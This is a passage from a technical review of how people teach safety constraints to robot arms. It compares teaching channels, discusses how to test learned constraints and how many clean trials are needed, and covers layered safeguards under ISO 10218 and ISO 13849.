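On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave hand guidance an average of 1.7 for mental demand, compared with 3.9 for the joystick and 3.7 for the tracked hand. Frustration averaged 2.1 for hand guidance, 3.6 for the joystick and 3.0 for the tracked hand. The joystick was the least physically demanding. Everyone who answered found hand guidance the easiest method. Five people would choose it for similar tasks in future, and two preferred the tracked hand.

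These answers seem to come from seven people rather than eight, because all the published averages are multiples of one-seventh. If seven people picked among three methods at random, all seven would agree about one time in 700, so the result for ease is convincing. Five or more would agree about one time in seven, so the result for future use is much weaker.

Roughly 4% of demonstrations were unsafe to replay. This is the study's only safety figure, and the paper does not break it down by channel, so it does not help to choose one. Hand guidance was quicker and easier, but whether it was also safer is unknown.

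### How each channel's errors could distort a constraint

Vanc and colleagues found that joystick paths were more broken up, because people had to split a motion into separate commands. Suppose someone working one stick at a time moves the cup 30 cm to the right and then 40 cm forwards. The path is 70 cm long, although the straight line is 50 cm. A program that infers constraints from detours may wrongly conclude that something on the straight line is forbidden.

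Hand tracking produced noisy motion when people tried to turn the gripper precisely. A brief wobble may not matter when teaching a task, but it can make a learned safety limit too loose. For example, a user might mean to keep the cup within 10 degrees of upright while tracking errors add as much as 6 degrees. A program that treats every demonstrated tilt as safe would then allow up to 16 degrees, which exceeds the coffee arm's 15-degree limit.

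Some errors came from the teacher rather than the channel. People who hesitated, kept readjusting the gripper or forgot the final step gave demonstrations that were less likely to work. Successful demonstrators seemed to plan the whole motion before they touched the robot, and repeated attempts were usually more direct. A user should therefore practise a few times and discard the practice recordings before teaching a limit.

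### A second test of hand guidance

In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hand guidance to control a robot arm fitted with a many-jointed hand. The operator moved the arm by a handle with one hand, while a webcam tracked the fingers of the other and the robot's fingers copied them. Ten newcomers compared this with two forms of remote control for the arm, one that tracked a phone and one that used a camera to track the operator's wrist. The five tasks included pulling out a Jenga block, unplugging a USB connector and typing on a keyboard.

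Each person had 11 minutes of recorded time per method, for a group total of 110 minutes per method. In that time, hand guidance produced 481 successful demonstrations (one every 14 s), the phone 151 (one every 44 s) and the camera 28 (one every 236 s). The phone took about three times as long per success as hand guidance, much like the joystick in the cable task.

Average workload, where lower is better, was 2.01 for hand guidance, 3.08 for the phone and 3.81 for the camera. The p-value for hand guidance against the camera, 0.00195, is the smallest possible with ten people, so all ten must have found hand guidance less work. The exception was physical demand, where hand guidance scored worst, at 3.23, compared with 2.72 for the phone and 2.62 for the camera.

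The study cannot show which part of remote control caused the trouble, because the methods differed in delay, the feel of contact and how the operator's movements mapped onto the robot's. Kim and colleagues also note that their method needs both of the operator's hands for a single arm and may work less well with heavier arms.

### Better data, but heavier work

A demonstration that replays well may still be poor training data. In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) therefore trained policies on demonstrations given by hand guidance, a VR controller and a 3D mouse. One person gave all the demonstrations, 100 per channel for each of three tasks, to keep personal style out of the comparison. Each policy then had 20 attempts.

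Hand guidance gave the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down. It did worse at pressing the pump of a hand-sanitiser bottle, because it recorded where the gripper went but not how hard the person pushed.

The arm's controller works like a spring, pushing harder the further the gripper is from its target. Suppose the pump resists with 20 N over a 2 cm stroke, and the controller pushes with 10 N for every centimetre that remains. If the robot aims for the recorded end of the stroke, it pushes with 20 N at the top, which only balances the pump, so the gripper stalls. The researchers added the shortfall to the target and replayed the motion, which worked but made the recorded actions jerky. Similarly, guiding the arm gently against a surface does not teach it a maximum force unless a sensor measures the push.

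In a separate user study, 12 computing and engineering students aged 19 to 29 tried all three channels. They needed less practice to feel confident with hand guidance, and rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but more physically demanding. Most still said they would use remote control to collect data on a large scale.

That preference matters more to a company that needs thousands of demonstrations than to someone at home who wants to teach a tilt limit once.

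Hand-guided motions were more consistent, while remote control covered a wider range of positions. Consistency helps a robot that copies actions, but variety may be more useful when a robot learns a safe set, because unvisited positions remain undecided and the robot may needlessly avoid them. The benefit disappears if the extra positions come from clumsy steering, since some of them may be unsafe.

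### Teaching with a virtual arm

With augmented reality, users don't have to move the weight of a real arm. *EVE* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes an iPad app that shows a virtual arm on a real table. Users move the virtual arm with their hands, view it from different sides and replay the motion before accepting it. Fourteen people (average age 22.6) compared the app with hand guidance, VR remote control and an earlier augmented-reality app. They had to toggle a switch, sort food or sweep a table among obstacles.

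A demonstration failed if the robot hit anything other than its target, which makes this one of the few comparisons with a safety condition. EVE had the highest success rate in all three tasks. However, an experimenter had to judge by eye whether its virtual arm had passed through an object, while a collision with a real arm usually moves something. Any grazes the experimenter missed would have inflated EVE's success rate.

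On a usability scale from 0 to 100, hand guidance scored 86.0, EVE 77.8, the earlier app 59.0 and VR control 27.3. The paper describes EVE as comparable to hand guidance because the overall difference was not significant, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that the two are equally usable. For sorting food, hand guidance scored significantly higher than EVE, at 88.0 to 71.0. VR control scored low partly because people had only 30 seconds to practise and saw the scene as a cloud of points on a flat monitor.

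The demonstrations were also less useful for training than their ratings suggest. A real robot trained on six of them toggled the switch in 30% of 30 attempts, compared with 20% when trained on data from the earlier app. The researchers did not train a policy on hand-guided data for comparison.

For teaching constraints, a virtual arm has an advantage that this study did not test. Users can put it into positions that would be dangerous with a real arm, such as tipping a cup over a keyboard or holding a gripper against someone's face. They could therefore record examples of unsafe states without risk, whereas collecting these by hand guidance is awkward. However, users need to know what the virtual arm will do by itself. Many failed with the earlier app because they assumed the arm would avoid obstacles automatically.

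### Using more than one channel

Li and her co-authors suggest collecting a few demonstrations by hand guidance and the rest by remote control. For the drawer and the glass, they report that policies trained on such mixtures performed 20% better on average than those trained on one channel. The gain over the best single channel can be much smaller. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones, a difference of one attempt in 20.

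Corrections and rankings can complement demonstrations too. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score the person's motion above slightly altered versions of it. The same network can learn from whole demonstrations, pushes that fix part of a motion, and rankings of the robot's own attempts.

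The clearest test of mixing types of input used simulated people to teach a robot arm to carry coffee low over a table or around a laptop. Each simulated teacher gave six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings produced better motions than six inputs of one type or three each of two types. Corrections were the most valuable type, probably because each one responded to what the robot had just learned, whereas all the demonstrations came before any learning.

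Fifteen real people then taught a robot arm, five for each task. One task was to stay away from the user, which is closer to a safety constraint than anything in the other comparisons of physical teaching. In that task, with two inputs of each kind, the robot's final motion was significantly closer to the ideal than with any of three other learning methods. Those methods also processed the data differently, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to combining channels.

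Participants thought the mixed method learned better, but they did not find it significantly easier to use or clearly say they liked giving several kinds of feedback. That seems a good reason to add a second channel only when it supplies something the first one lacks. Like other learned scores, the result is still a preference that a large enough reward could outweigh.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

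A push changes several features at once, so the robot may misread what the user meant to correct. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) suggest keeping the robot's motion fixed and moving the objects. If the robot replays the same path and the user slides the laptop aside until the motion looks acceptable, only the laptop's position can explain the improvement.

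The test used a cup standing next to the laptop. When the examples were arm movements away from the laptop, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the examples were of moving the laptop, one model learned to avoid the laptop itself, wherever it stood. Two others avoided too wide an area, and an older method that did not describe the objects' relation to the gripper learned almost nothing useful.

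When the robot's arm is carrying the cup, a push on the arm changes the cup's distance from the laptop, so the paper goes too far when it argues that no correction of the robot can convey "keep the cup away from the laptop". The claim is true of a cup standing on the table. In a simpler scene without a second object, all the models learned to avoid the laptop from arm movements alone. The real benefit of moving objects is that it rules out rival explanations.

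It could also show how much distance the user wants. Suppose the path passes 10 cm from the laptop and the user slides it out to 25 cm. The minimum distance the user accepts is between those values, and close to 25 cm if the user stopped as soon as the motion looked acceptable. Ngui and colleagues leave such measurements for future work. They also generated all the examples themselves, so nobody knows whether ordinary users would find this natural.

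### Who took part

The five comparisons of physical, remote and virtual teaching had 59 participants in total. Where the papers give ages, most participants were students or young adults, and all 12 of Li's participants studied computing or engineering. Older people may find a heavy arm more tiring and a gamepad less familiar, so the differences between channels could change in size and the channels could rank differently.

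Sketching has better evidence of this kind. In *AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 32 people drew instructions on a photograph of a room, such as to wipe part of a table while avoiding a cup.

| Group | Tasks completed | Time to give an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people aged 65 to 80 | 90.0% | 62.5 s |
| Eight people told not to speak | 93.8% | 55.1 s |
| Seven people with little technical experience | 85.7% | 68.3 s |
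| Seven people used to technology | 96.4% | 49.8 s |

The groups are small, and people who agree not to speak for an hour may differ from people who cannot speak. Still, age and inexperience slowed these users by seconds but did not stop them. An attempt counted as complete only if the robot avoided safety violations. An expert also rated how closely the robot's movements matched each sketch, and the groups' averages ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. For a safety constraint, a more useful measure would be how many centimetres the robot strayed into an area it should have avoided.

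### Which channel suits which constraint

None of these studies had people teach the same safety constraint through every channel, so the table draws on both how each channel works and the evidence on its use. It also includes spoken and typed rules because they can express relations and conditions that the other channels leave ambiguous.

| Channel | Suits | Does not suit | Effort | Typical error | Evidence for constraints |
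|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | Angles, positions of the whole arm | Speed, force, conditions | About 20 s per demonstration, physically tiring | Careless stretches count as safe | Modest: 12 people supplied limits |
| Push | Distances and regions on the robot's usual paths | Conditions | About 7 corrections on a real arm | Edges the robot never approached stay open | Modest: 15 people taught constraints |
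| Remote control | Distances at full speed, dangerous loads | Fine angles, conditions | 1.5 to 3 times as long as hand guidance | Late takeovers, detours caused by the controls | Weak: mostly tasks |
| Gesture signal or pointing | Stopping, picking out an object | Almost any limit with a number | Slight, but tiring if held | Missed signal, wrong object | Weak: mostly recognition tests |
| Drawn boundary | Fixed regions | Moving people, angles, force | About 40 s with an augmented-reality tablet | Edge several centimetres off, wrong side forbidden | Strongest, but for floor robots |
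| Label | Spills, falls and other outcomes | Exact distances | Seconds each, often for thousands of images | Late or unclear labels | Weak: researchers did most of the labelling |
| Spoken or typed rule | Relations, conditions | Exact limits, unless the user gives a number | A few minutes | Missing number, misread intention | Weak: 22 people judged filmed or simulated robots |

Hand guidance has done best in comparisons of ways to teach robots tasks, but drawn boundaries have been tested more directly for teaching safety constraints. A user who chose hand guidance for everything because people like it would have to show the robot the edges of a forbidden region point by point, though they could mark those edges on a tablet in under a minute.

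### Choosing for the coffee arm

The coffee arm needs three limits, which suit different channels. The laptop rule relates liquids to electronics, so the user should state it in words. A system like the one in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* can extend it from the laptop to other electronics. The robot should then highlight every object the rule now covers, so the user can remove any that don't belong or add any the robot missed.

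Hand guidance is the best way to teach a tilt limit, as in the coffee study. The teacher can see the limit by using a cup of cold water filled to the usual level, with the laptop out of the way.

Hand guidance is a poor way to set how far the arm should stay from a person, because the user would be judging an arm that moves only when they move it. A better method is for the arm to approach at its normal delivery speed, carrying nothing and staying well outside the engineers' minimum distance, until the user signals that it is close enough. The program must then add the distance the arm covered during the user's reaction time. Since people's limits differ so much, each regular user should set their own distance.

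The user pushes the arm last, to correct it where it still comes too close to the laptop. If the robot does not seem to have identified which object a push was about, the user can slide the laptop aside and have the robot replay the path. This order follows Mehta and Losey's, in which demonstrations give the outline and corrections fill in the details.

### When the user cannot push an arm

People with paralysis may have the most to gain from a robot arm that brings them coffee, but they may be unable to guide it, push it or hold a tablet. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested three alternatives with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot preparing a meal, then set its speed, its distance from them and how often it announced its actions.

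Choosing levels on a questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average. Commenting freely in speech or text took 6 minutes 16 seconds, and some comments were only four words long. The third method required 153 comparisons between pairs of settings, and participants had completed about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken almost two hours.

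Free comments were much less demanding than the comparisons. They also scored lower than the questionnaire for mental and physical demand, but slightly higher on average for effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the higher averages to one participant who was already exhausted from the comparisons.

A language model turned each comment into rules. For example, "that scared me, it's too fast!" could become a rule that slows the robot whenever it approaches the user. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what the users wanted. A second language model checked only the rules' structure, such as whether every branch ended in a permitted setting, so it would pass a well-formed rule that set a dangerous distance.

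For this user, a short questionnaire is the simplest way to set distance and speed, and speech is better for the laptop rule and for exceptions. The study used the levels "low", "medium" and "high", which someone must first convert to centimetres. The user should then see the real arm stop at the resulting distance before accepting it. Shankar and colleagues showed only videos and did not run the finished rules on a robot.

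A carer can teach the tilt limit by hand guidance, because the limit depends mainly on the cup and how full it is. The carer can also demonstrate the deliveries, but should not choose the distance from the user's face, because that depends on the user's comfort.

People who cannot use their hands can still correct a robot. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes a robot that people with limited mobility drive with a mouth-operated controller and voice commands. Its point-and-click function could also let them draw a boundary or label an image. For people who also cannot speak, *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2026) describes a robotic arm controlled by gaze alone. The user looks at a symbol to select an object and a task, then watches the robot and corrects it. Gaze seems suitable for choosing between "safe" and "unsafe" when there is no hurry,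 but it is a doubtful way to stop the arm, because a frightened person will probably look at the arm rather than a symbol.

### Choosing for the shared bench

The worker's half of the factory bench is a fixed region, so a drawn boundary is the natural choice. Users preferred the augmented-reality tablet for marking floors, but the bench needs a three-dimensional zone that also applies to the robot's elbow and whatever its gripper holds. With the real arm at rest, a worker could place the zone in augmented reality and move a virtual arm through it to see which poses the zone blocks.

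Hand guidance is useful for checking those poses on the real arm. An engineer can lead the gripper along its normal path and see whether the elbow crosses the line. If the arm carries a blade, remote control is better despite the extra time, because nobody has to hold a moving arm near the blade.

Engineers should set the minimum distance, top speed and maximum force from their safety assessment. Workers can ask for more distance by signalling as the arm approaches at working speed, and each worker's setting should apply only while that person is at the bench. Pushes can refine the arm's path during a slow trial run, but they should not be able to shrink the drawn zone, because a worker who shoves the arm away in a hurry may push it towards a colleague.

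## Testing what the robot has learned

A learned constraint can be wrong in places the teacher never checks. For example, people who taught a drone to fly through a gate left the gate's bottom edge unconstrained, yet most of their flights still succeeded. A good test checks the constraint's boundary directly, before the robot carries anything hot, sharp or fragile.

### A test procedure

For the coffee arm, the user could proceed as follows:

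1. Look at the boundary the robot has learned, for example as a coloured surface in augmented reality, and compare it with the intended one.
2. Replace anything that could do or suffer harm: cold water for the coffee, a broken laptop for the working one, a dummy for the person.
3. Command the arm to cross the boundary from several directions. Each crossing is a missed violation.
4. Command it to move close to the boundary on the permitted side. Each refusal is a needless restriction.
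5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the laptop in new positions, and along stretches of the boundary where nobody gave feedback.

Seeing the boundary may also put people at ease. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), one participant found the arm less frightening after learning where it would stop. But a display shows only what the robot has learned, so the user still has to check that the arm stays within the boundary.

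Objects that stand in for the real ones during a test must trigger the same rule. If the robot recognises objects from camera images, a cardboard box in place of the laptop will not test the rule about laptops, and an empty cup may not trigger a rule about liquids.

*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter that had to let a humanoid's tool reach one switch but keep it 5 cm from a neighbouring one. The power was off, and an operator in virtual reality steered the robot's arm. In each of 12 rounds, the operator first tried to work the permitted switch and then deliberately steered towards the forbidden one. The tool worked the permitted switch in 10 rounds and never touched the forbidden one. The operator attributed the two failures to the arm's limited reach. If so, the filter was not being needlessly restrictive, but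 a tester would need a record of when it intervened to confirm this.

The robot's log listed 49 mm as the tool's closest approach to the switches, but the robot calculated that distance from its own camera-based model of them. If the model had placed a switch 2 cm from its true position, the log would still have shown 49 mm. A tape measure or a separate camera would provide an independent check.

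Most probes should fall within a few centimetres of the boundary, where small errors show up. *ROBOGATE* (2026) applies this idea to task failures by concentrating its trials where the robot succeeds about half the time. A few probes should still go deep into the forbidden region, in case the learned constraint wrongly allows part of it.

The two kinds of error must be counted separately because a robot that refuses to move has no missed violations. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that developers may already have tuned a classifier to pass a test that allows no failures. An arm tuned that way could pass step 3 but be useless in step 4.

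When rules depend on the situation, the tester should also check that the robot applies the right ones. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) tests this with 93 candidate rules and 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene. It scores missed rules separately from irrelevant ones and treats misses as more serious. Its learned model did better than a search for rules with a similar meaning, but still found only a limited share of the applicable rules.

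### How many clean trials are enough

If the true violation rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean trials | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

SECURE's 10 clean food-cutting runs are therefore compatible with danger in up to 26% of runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends estimating this upper limit as 3/n for samples above 30, where n is the number of trials. With 10 trials, that shortcut would give 30%. The guide also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. This matters here too, because a trial is clean only if someone would have noticed a violation.

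One violation in the series raises the number of trials needed for a 1% limit to 473. Most users would instead correct the constraint and start counting again. But an arm that violates its constraint in 20% of trials has an 11% chance of completing ten trials without a violation, so a user who keeps making small changes and restarting will eventually see it pass.

These rates apply when the arm is deliberately sent toward the boundary, which it approaches less often in daily use. Suppose the arm makes ten deliveries a day and approaches the boundary in one delivery out of 20. A miss rate of 26% would cause a violation about every eight days, and a rate of 1% about every 200 days. Even the lower rate is too high if a violation means hot coffee spilled on someone's face, so the engineers' own limits must still apply.

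Running 300 one-minute trials takes five hours, and few households will spend that long on testing. The manufacturer can do much of the testing of brakes and sensors. Software can also check the learned constraint against thousands of recorded positions without moving the arm, as long as someone has labelled those positions.

### Why repeating the lesson proves little

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests policies in simulation, makes its trials independent by resetting the simulator and drawing a new starting state for each one. Home tests rarely do anything similar. Suppose a user puts the laptop in ten randomly chosen positions and runs 30 trials in each. If the arm always passes or always fails in a given position, those 300 trials contain only ten independent results, and the limit is 26% again. The user would learn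 more by testing additional positions than by repeating trials in the same ones.

The limit also applies only to the conditions tested. *Physical AI* notes that new runs in the same kitchen with the same objects and camera do not show that a robot can cope elsewhere. Suppose tests show a violation rate of at most 1% in the kitchen, but a tenth of deliveries go to the study. If every delivery to the study violates the constraint, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. Likewise, a test with the person who set a distance does not show whether that distance suits a guest.

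*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found that task performance was most sensitive to the object's position, slightly less to the camera's viewpoint and least to the height of the table, which gives some guidance on what to vary. The tester should also move the laptop while the arm is moving, because all 14 policies in *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) completed fewer tasks when the scene changed partway through, and one fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. The tester should try new objects too, since the filters in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* transferred unevenly to unfamiliar objects, colours and shapes.

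### Keeping every constraint that fits the lessons

A program can also track which constraints remain possible after the demonstrations. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) look for every constraint that would explain the demonstrations. They assume that no small change could have improved the demonstrated path without breaking a rule. If boxes describe the forbidden region, the program finds the largest block of box dimensions that fits the data, sets it aside and repeats the search until no fitting dimensions remain. They prove that this search ends and finds every box constraint that fits.

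States that every remaining constraint allows are guaranteed safe, those that every one forbids are guaranteed unsafe, and the rest are undecided.

Suppose a laptop blocks a strip of a 100 cm wide table. The demonstrations show that the strip starts at 30 cm and extends to at least 40 cm, and a safe pass at 80 cm shows that it ends before that point. Positions below 30 cm and from 80 cm upwards are guaranteed safe, those between 30 and 40 cm are guaranteed unsafe, and those between 40 and 80 cm are undecided.

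Staying within the guaranteed-safe states is cautious, but these states can form a tiny area or disconnected regions, with no route from the start to the goal. Chou and colleagues therefore assign probabilities to the remaining constraints and plan a route that is safe with a chosen probability. If the strip is equally likely to end anywhere between 40 and 80 cm, a pass at 78 cm has a 5% chance of crossing the laptop, and a pass at 70 cm has a 25% chance. These figures depend on the assumed shape and the starting probabilities.

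The robot then gathers information about the constraint as it moves, and replans. This is reasonable if a mistake means brushing against a foam block, but near a person or a laptop the robot should ask the teacher instead. A question about 60 cm halves the 40 cm undecided stretch, and two more questions, each at the midpoint of what remains, shrink it to 5 cm. The tester can also use the undecided states to choose where to probe next.

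### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A filter that works from camera images has too many possible states for such a list. Its world model can also make wrong predictions with high confidence about situations missing from its training recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car entering a forbidden area that the recordings never covered, where the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

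UNISafe adds several small networks that each predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to be similar where recordings are plentiful and to differ where recordings are scarce. When the predictions differ by more than a set threshold, the filter treats this as a failure, just like a spill, and steers the robot away in advance. The paper also describes a version that halts the robot when even its safest action leads somewhere unfamiliar, so that a person can step in.

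The threshold for a block-tower task came from 30 recordings kept out of training. For each recording, the program found the disagreement level that 90% of the steps stayed below, and it used the 28th lowest of those 30 levels as the threshold. The filter then has at least a 90% chance of accepting at least 90% of the steps in a new recording of the same kind. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee that the filter will notice an unfamiliar one.

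The tower task was the game Jenga, in which a real arm had to pull out a block and place it on top without toppling the tower. Training used 720 recordings, of which 90 showed failures. The researchers then replayed the commands from 50 runs that had ended in a collapse:

| Filter | Runs that failed | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Without the uncertainty check | 82% | 8% |
| UNISafe | 8% | 19% |

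The difference is large, even though the researchers gave the other filter a stricter safety threshold. But with four failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. Every replayed run had originally failed, so the test also doesn't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a good run. The block arrangement stayed the same throughout, apart from small shifts.

The check helps most when examples of failure are scarce. In a simulated driving task with only 1,000 safe expert runs as data, UNISafe's average accuracy over safe and unsafe states was 84%. Without the check it was 50%, no better than guessing. Adding 1,000 random runs, some of them unsafe, raised accuracy to 97% with or without the check. A home user who records mostly safe deliveries is closer to the case with only safe runs.

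Seo and colleagues warn that a prediction can be wrong even in a familiar situation. The probes are therefore still needed, although UNISafe can reduce the number of surprises.

### The cost of too much caution

Another of their experiments shows what the extra caution costs. A simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
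|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without the uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Variant that confuses noise with unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last variant avoided slightly more failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The share of unfinished runs also depends on the robot's controller. When the controller had learned by copying demonstrations, UNISafe cut failures from 51% to 15% compared with the filter without the check, but unfinished runs rose from 7% to 28%.

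When danger is rare, most stops can be needless even if the filter is fairly accurate. Suppose an arm makes 3,000 deliveries a year, 30 of them dangerous. If the filter stops all 30 and also 5% of the safe ones, about 149 stops are needless, or five out of every six stops. A user might reasonably conclude that the constraint is too strict and loosen it or switch it off.

There is little direct evidence on how often users do this. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the annoyance. In the study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a bottle in the bin, and bet money on its next attempt. On a scale from −5 to 5, confidence fell by 2.46 points after the robot froze for 15 seconds, but by only 0.67 after it smoothly put a stapler in the bin instead. The evidence that the types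 of failure differed was weak (p = 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). Confidence rose when the robot froze and then finished the job, so a pause may do little harm to confidence if the robot recovers.

People also seem to accept a refusal when they understand the danger. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read about robots that received unsafe commands. On average, they rated their trust in robots that obeyed at 2.84 out of 7, compared with 6.11 for those that refused out of concern for people and 6.20 for those that proposed a safer alternative. These refusals were all justified, so the study offers little evidence about needless ones.

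Racing drivers in the study by Oh and colleagues felt more in control with a filter that intervened more often but more gently, so frequent interventions need not feel intrusive either. None of these three studies tested whether people would switch off a safety constraint.

The arm should slow down or take a detour where it can, and report what made it stop when it can't. It also needs a way to recover. In one of Liu's rounds, the arm froze for 61 seconds because the filter could not handle the tool's position, and it moved again only after the operator requested a return. If a user reports a needless stop, the program should offer to test and adjust that stretch of the boundary, so that switching off the whole constraint is not the easiest fix.

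### When to teach the constraint again

New furniture is the most obvious reason to repeat the probes. Liu and colleagues moved a simulated button panel without updating the filter's map. The robot still pressed the right button after the panel shifted 3 cm sideways, but never did after it rotated 5 degrees. The robot touched nothing forbidden in either run, but two runs are far too few to show that an outdated map is safe.

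A new tool changes the robot's reach, its weight and what it can damage. Wu and colleagues report that simulated systems that ignored the held tool sometimes pointed a knife at a person or carried a wet sponge over an electrical device. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), general rules such as avoiding people should transfer more easily than spatial limits, which someone must fit to the new tool.

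A new household member needs their own distance limit, even if the robot still passes every old test. Existing rules may also need new conditions, such as no hot drinks while a visiting toddler is in the room.

A software update is easier to overlook because nothing in the room changes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* calls for clear rules on what to validate again after a change to the robot, its sensors, its training data or its policy model. Even an unchanged constraint needs new tests if the controller changes, because the new controller may move the arm to places the old one never reached. The 300 clean trials are evidence only about the old version. The robot should save its probes, rerun them after each update with the stand-ins in place, and request new lessons wherever the results differ.

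## Overseeing robots in homes and factories

Once a taught constraint has passed its tests, it joins the other safeguards on a working robot. A robot that people can teach needs three layers of control:

| Layer | What it does | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| General planner | Turns a request such as "bring me a coffee" into a series of actions | The developer |
| Taught constraints | Change or block commands that would break a user's rule | Residents or workers |
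| Certified functions | Stop the robot, or limit its speed and force | The manufacturer and safety engineers |

The certified functions include the emergency stop and the enabling switch, which a person has to hold for the robot to move. These functions are limited but reliable. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls, grades them by performance level, from a to e. Level d, which is common for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. For a robot that runs 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one in 500 years. Trials cannot show similar reliability for a learned constraint. After 299 trials near the boundary without a violation, its violation rate could still be 1%.

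A taught constraint should therefore add to the certified limits and never loosen them. Suppose the arm at the shared bench moves at 0.5 m/s and needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake. In those 0.4 s, a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm and the arm covers 12.5 cm, so the engineers need at least 76.5 cm between them, plus a margin for sensor errors. If a worker teaches the arm to stay only 50 cm away, the engineers' larger distance still applies.

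The certified functions should also check each command last, because a taught barrier can require movement as well as prevent it. Suppose someone slides a laptop under the coffee arm, putting the cup 20 cm inside the forbidden distance. With α at 2 per second, the barrier condition requires the cup to retreat at 0.4 m/s or more. If the certified speed limit is 0.25 m/s, the arm should retreat at that speed.

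### Enforcing constraints below the planner

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model, GPT Astra, to direct a humanoid robot without the specially trained action model that usually sits between the two. The robot first explores the room, and the model builds a simulated copy of it. When someone makes a request, the model selects a target and a skill, such as walking, grasping, placing or opening a drawer. The skill carries out the movement and returns the result, which the model uses to select the next step. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer that was initially out of view.

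Instructing such a model never to carry drinks over a laptop would be a weak safeguard. The model chooses where to put the cup, but the skill moves the arm there, so the cup could cross the laptop on its way to a permitted spot. The skills can also retry a failed movement without calling the model again. If developers swap the model for another, the new one may follow the instruction less reliably. A model may also answer too slowly. If it takes 2 s to answer while the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the cup travels 1 m in that time.

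A filter below the skills checks every command, whichever model or skill produced it. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use such a filter to enforce a minimum distance between the robot and people. Standard methods assume that a person keeps moving at a constant speed, which causes unnecessary stops. Their filter also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the robot and person will come while the robot brakes. The better of their two versions reduced the robot's average deviation from its planned path by 63% compared with the other.

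The filter still depends on facts from the layers above, such as which object is the laptop and whether the cup is full. When a fact is missing, the filter should default to the stricter case, for example by treating every cup as full. Some rules, such as "only give medicine to the person it belongs to", don't concern motion. For these, ordinary software between the planner and the skills could check requests, such as each request to open the medicine drawer. The planner should also be given the constraints, or it may keep requesting actions that the filter blocks.

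### What factory standards require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, both revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation. Part 1 counts whatever is used to teach the robot, including software, as part of the robot. That seems to include the tablet a worker uses to draw a zone at the shared bench.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the safety functions in Part 2, with the performance level that applies by default:

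| Function | Effect | Required? | Default level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Stops all hazardous functions | Always | c |
| Protective stop | Stops the hazards that protective devices guard against | Always | d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop | Under certain conditions | d |
| Reduced speed | Limits speed to 250 mm/s or less | Always | d |

A person triggers the emergency stop, whereas a sensor or a gate can trigger a protective stop automatically. The emergency stop probably has the lower default level because it is a backup for when other protection fails. Designers can choose a different level if they do a more comprehensive risk assessment. The revision also requires a safe normal stop, for example at the end of a shift, partly so that people don't use the emergency stop for this.

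Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the revision treats hand guidance as an integrated safety function. An annex to the European edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), links the hand-guiding clause to legal requirements on control devices, edges, vibration and the control of movement. The standard also refers to three-position enabling switches, which let the robot move only while the switch is in its middle position, so the robot stops if a frightened person lets go or squeezes harder. Someone holding the switch while guiding a robot arm has only one hand free for teaching.

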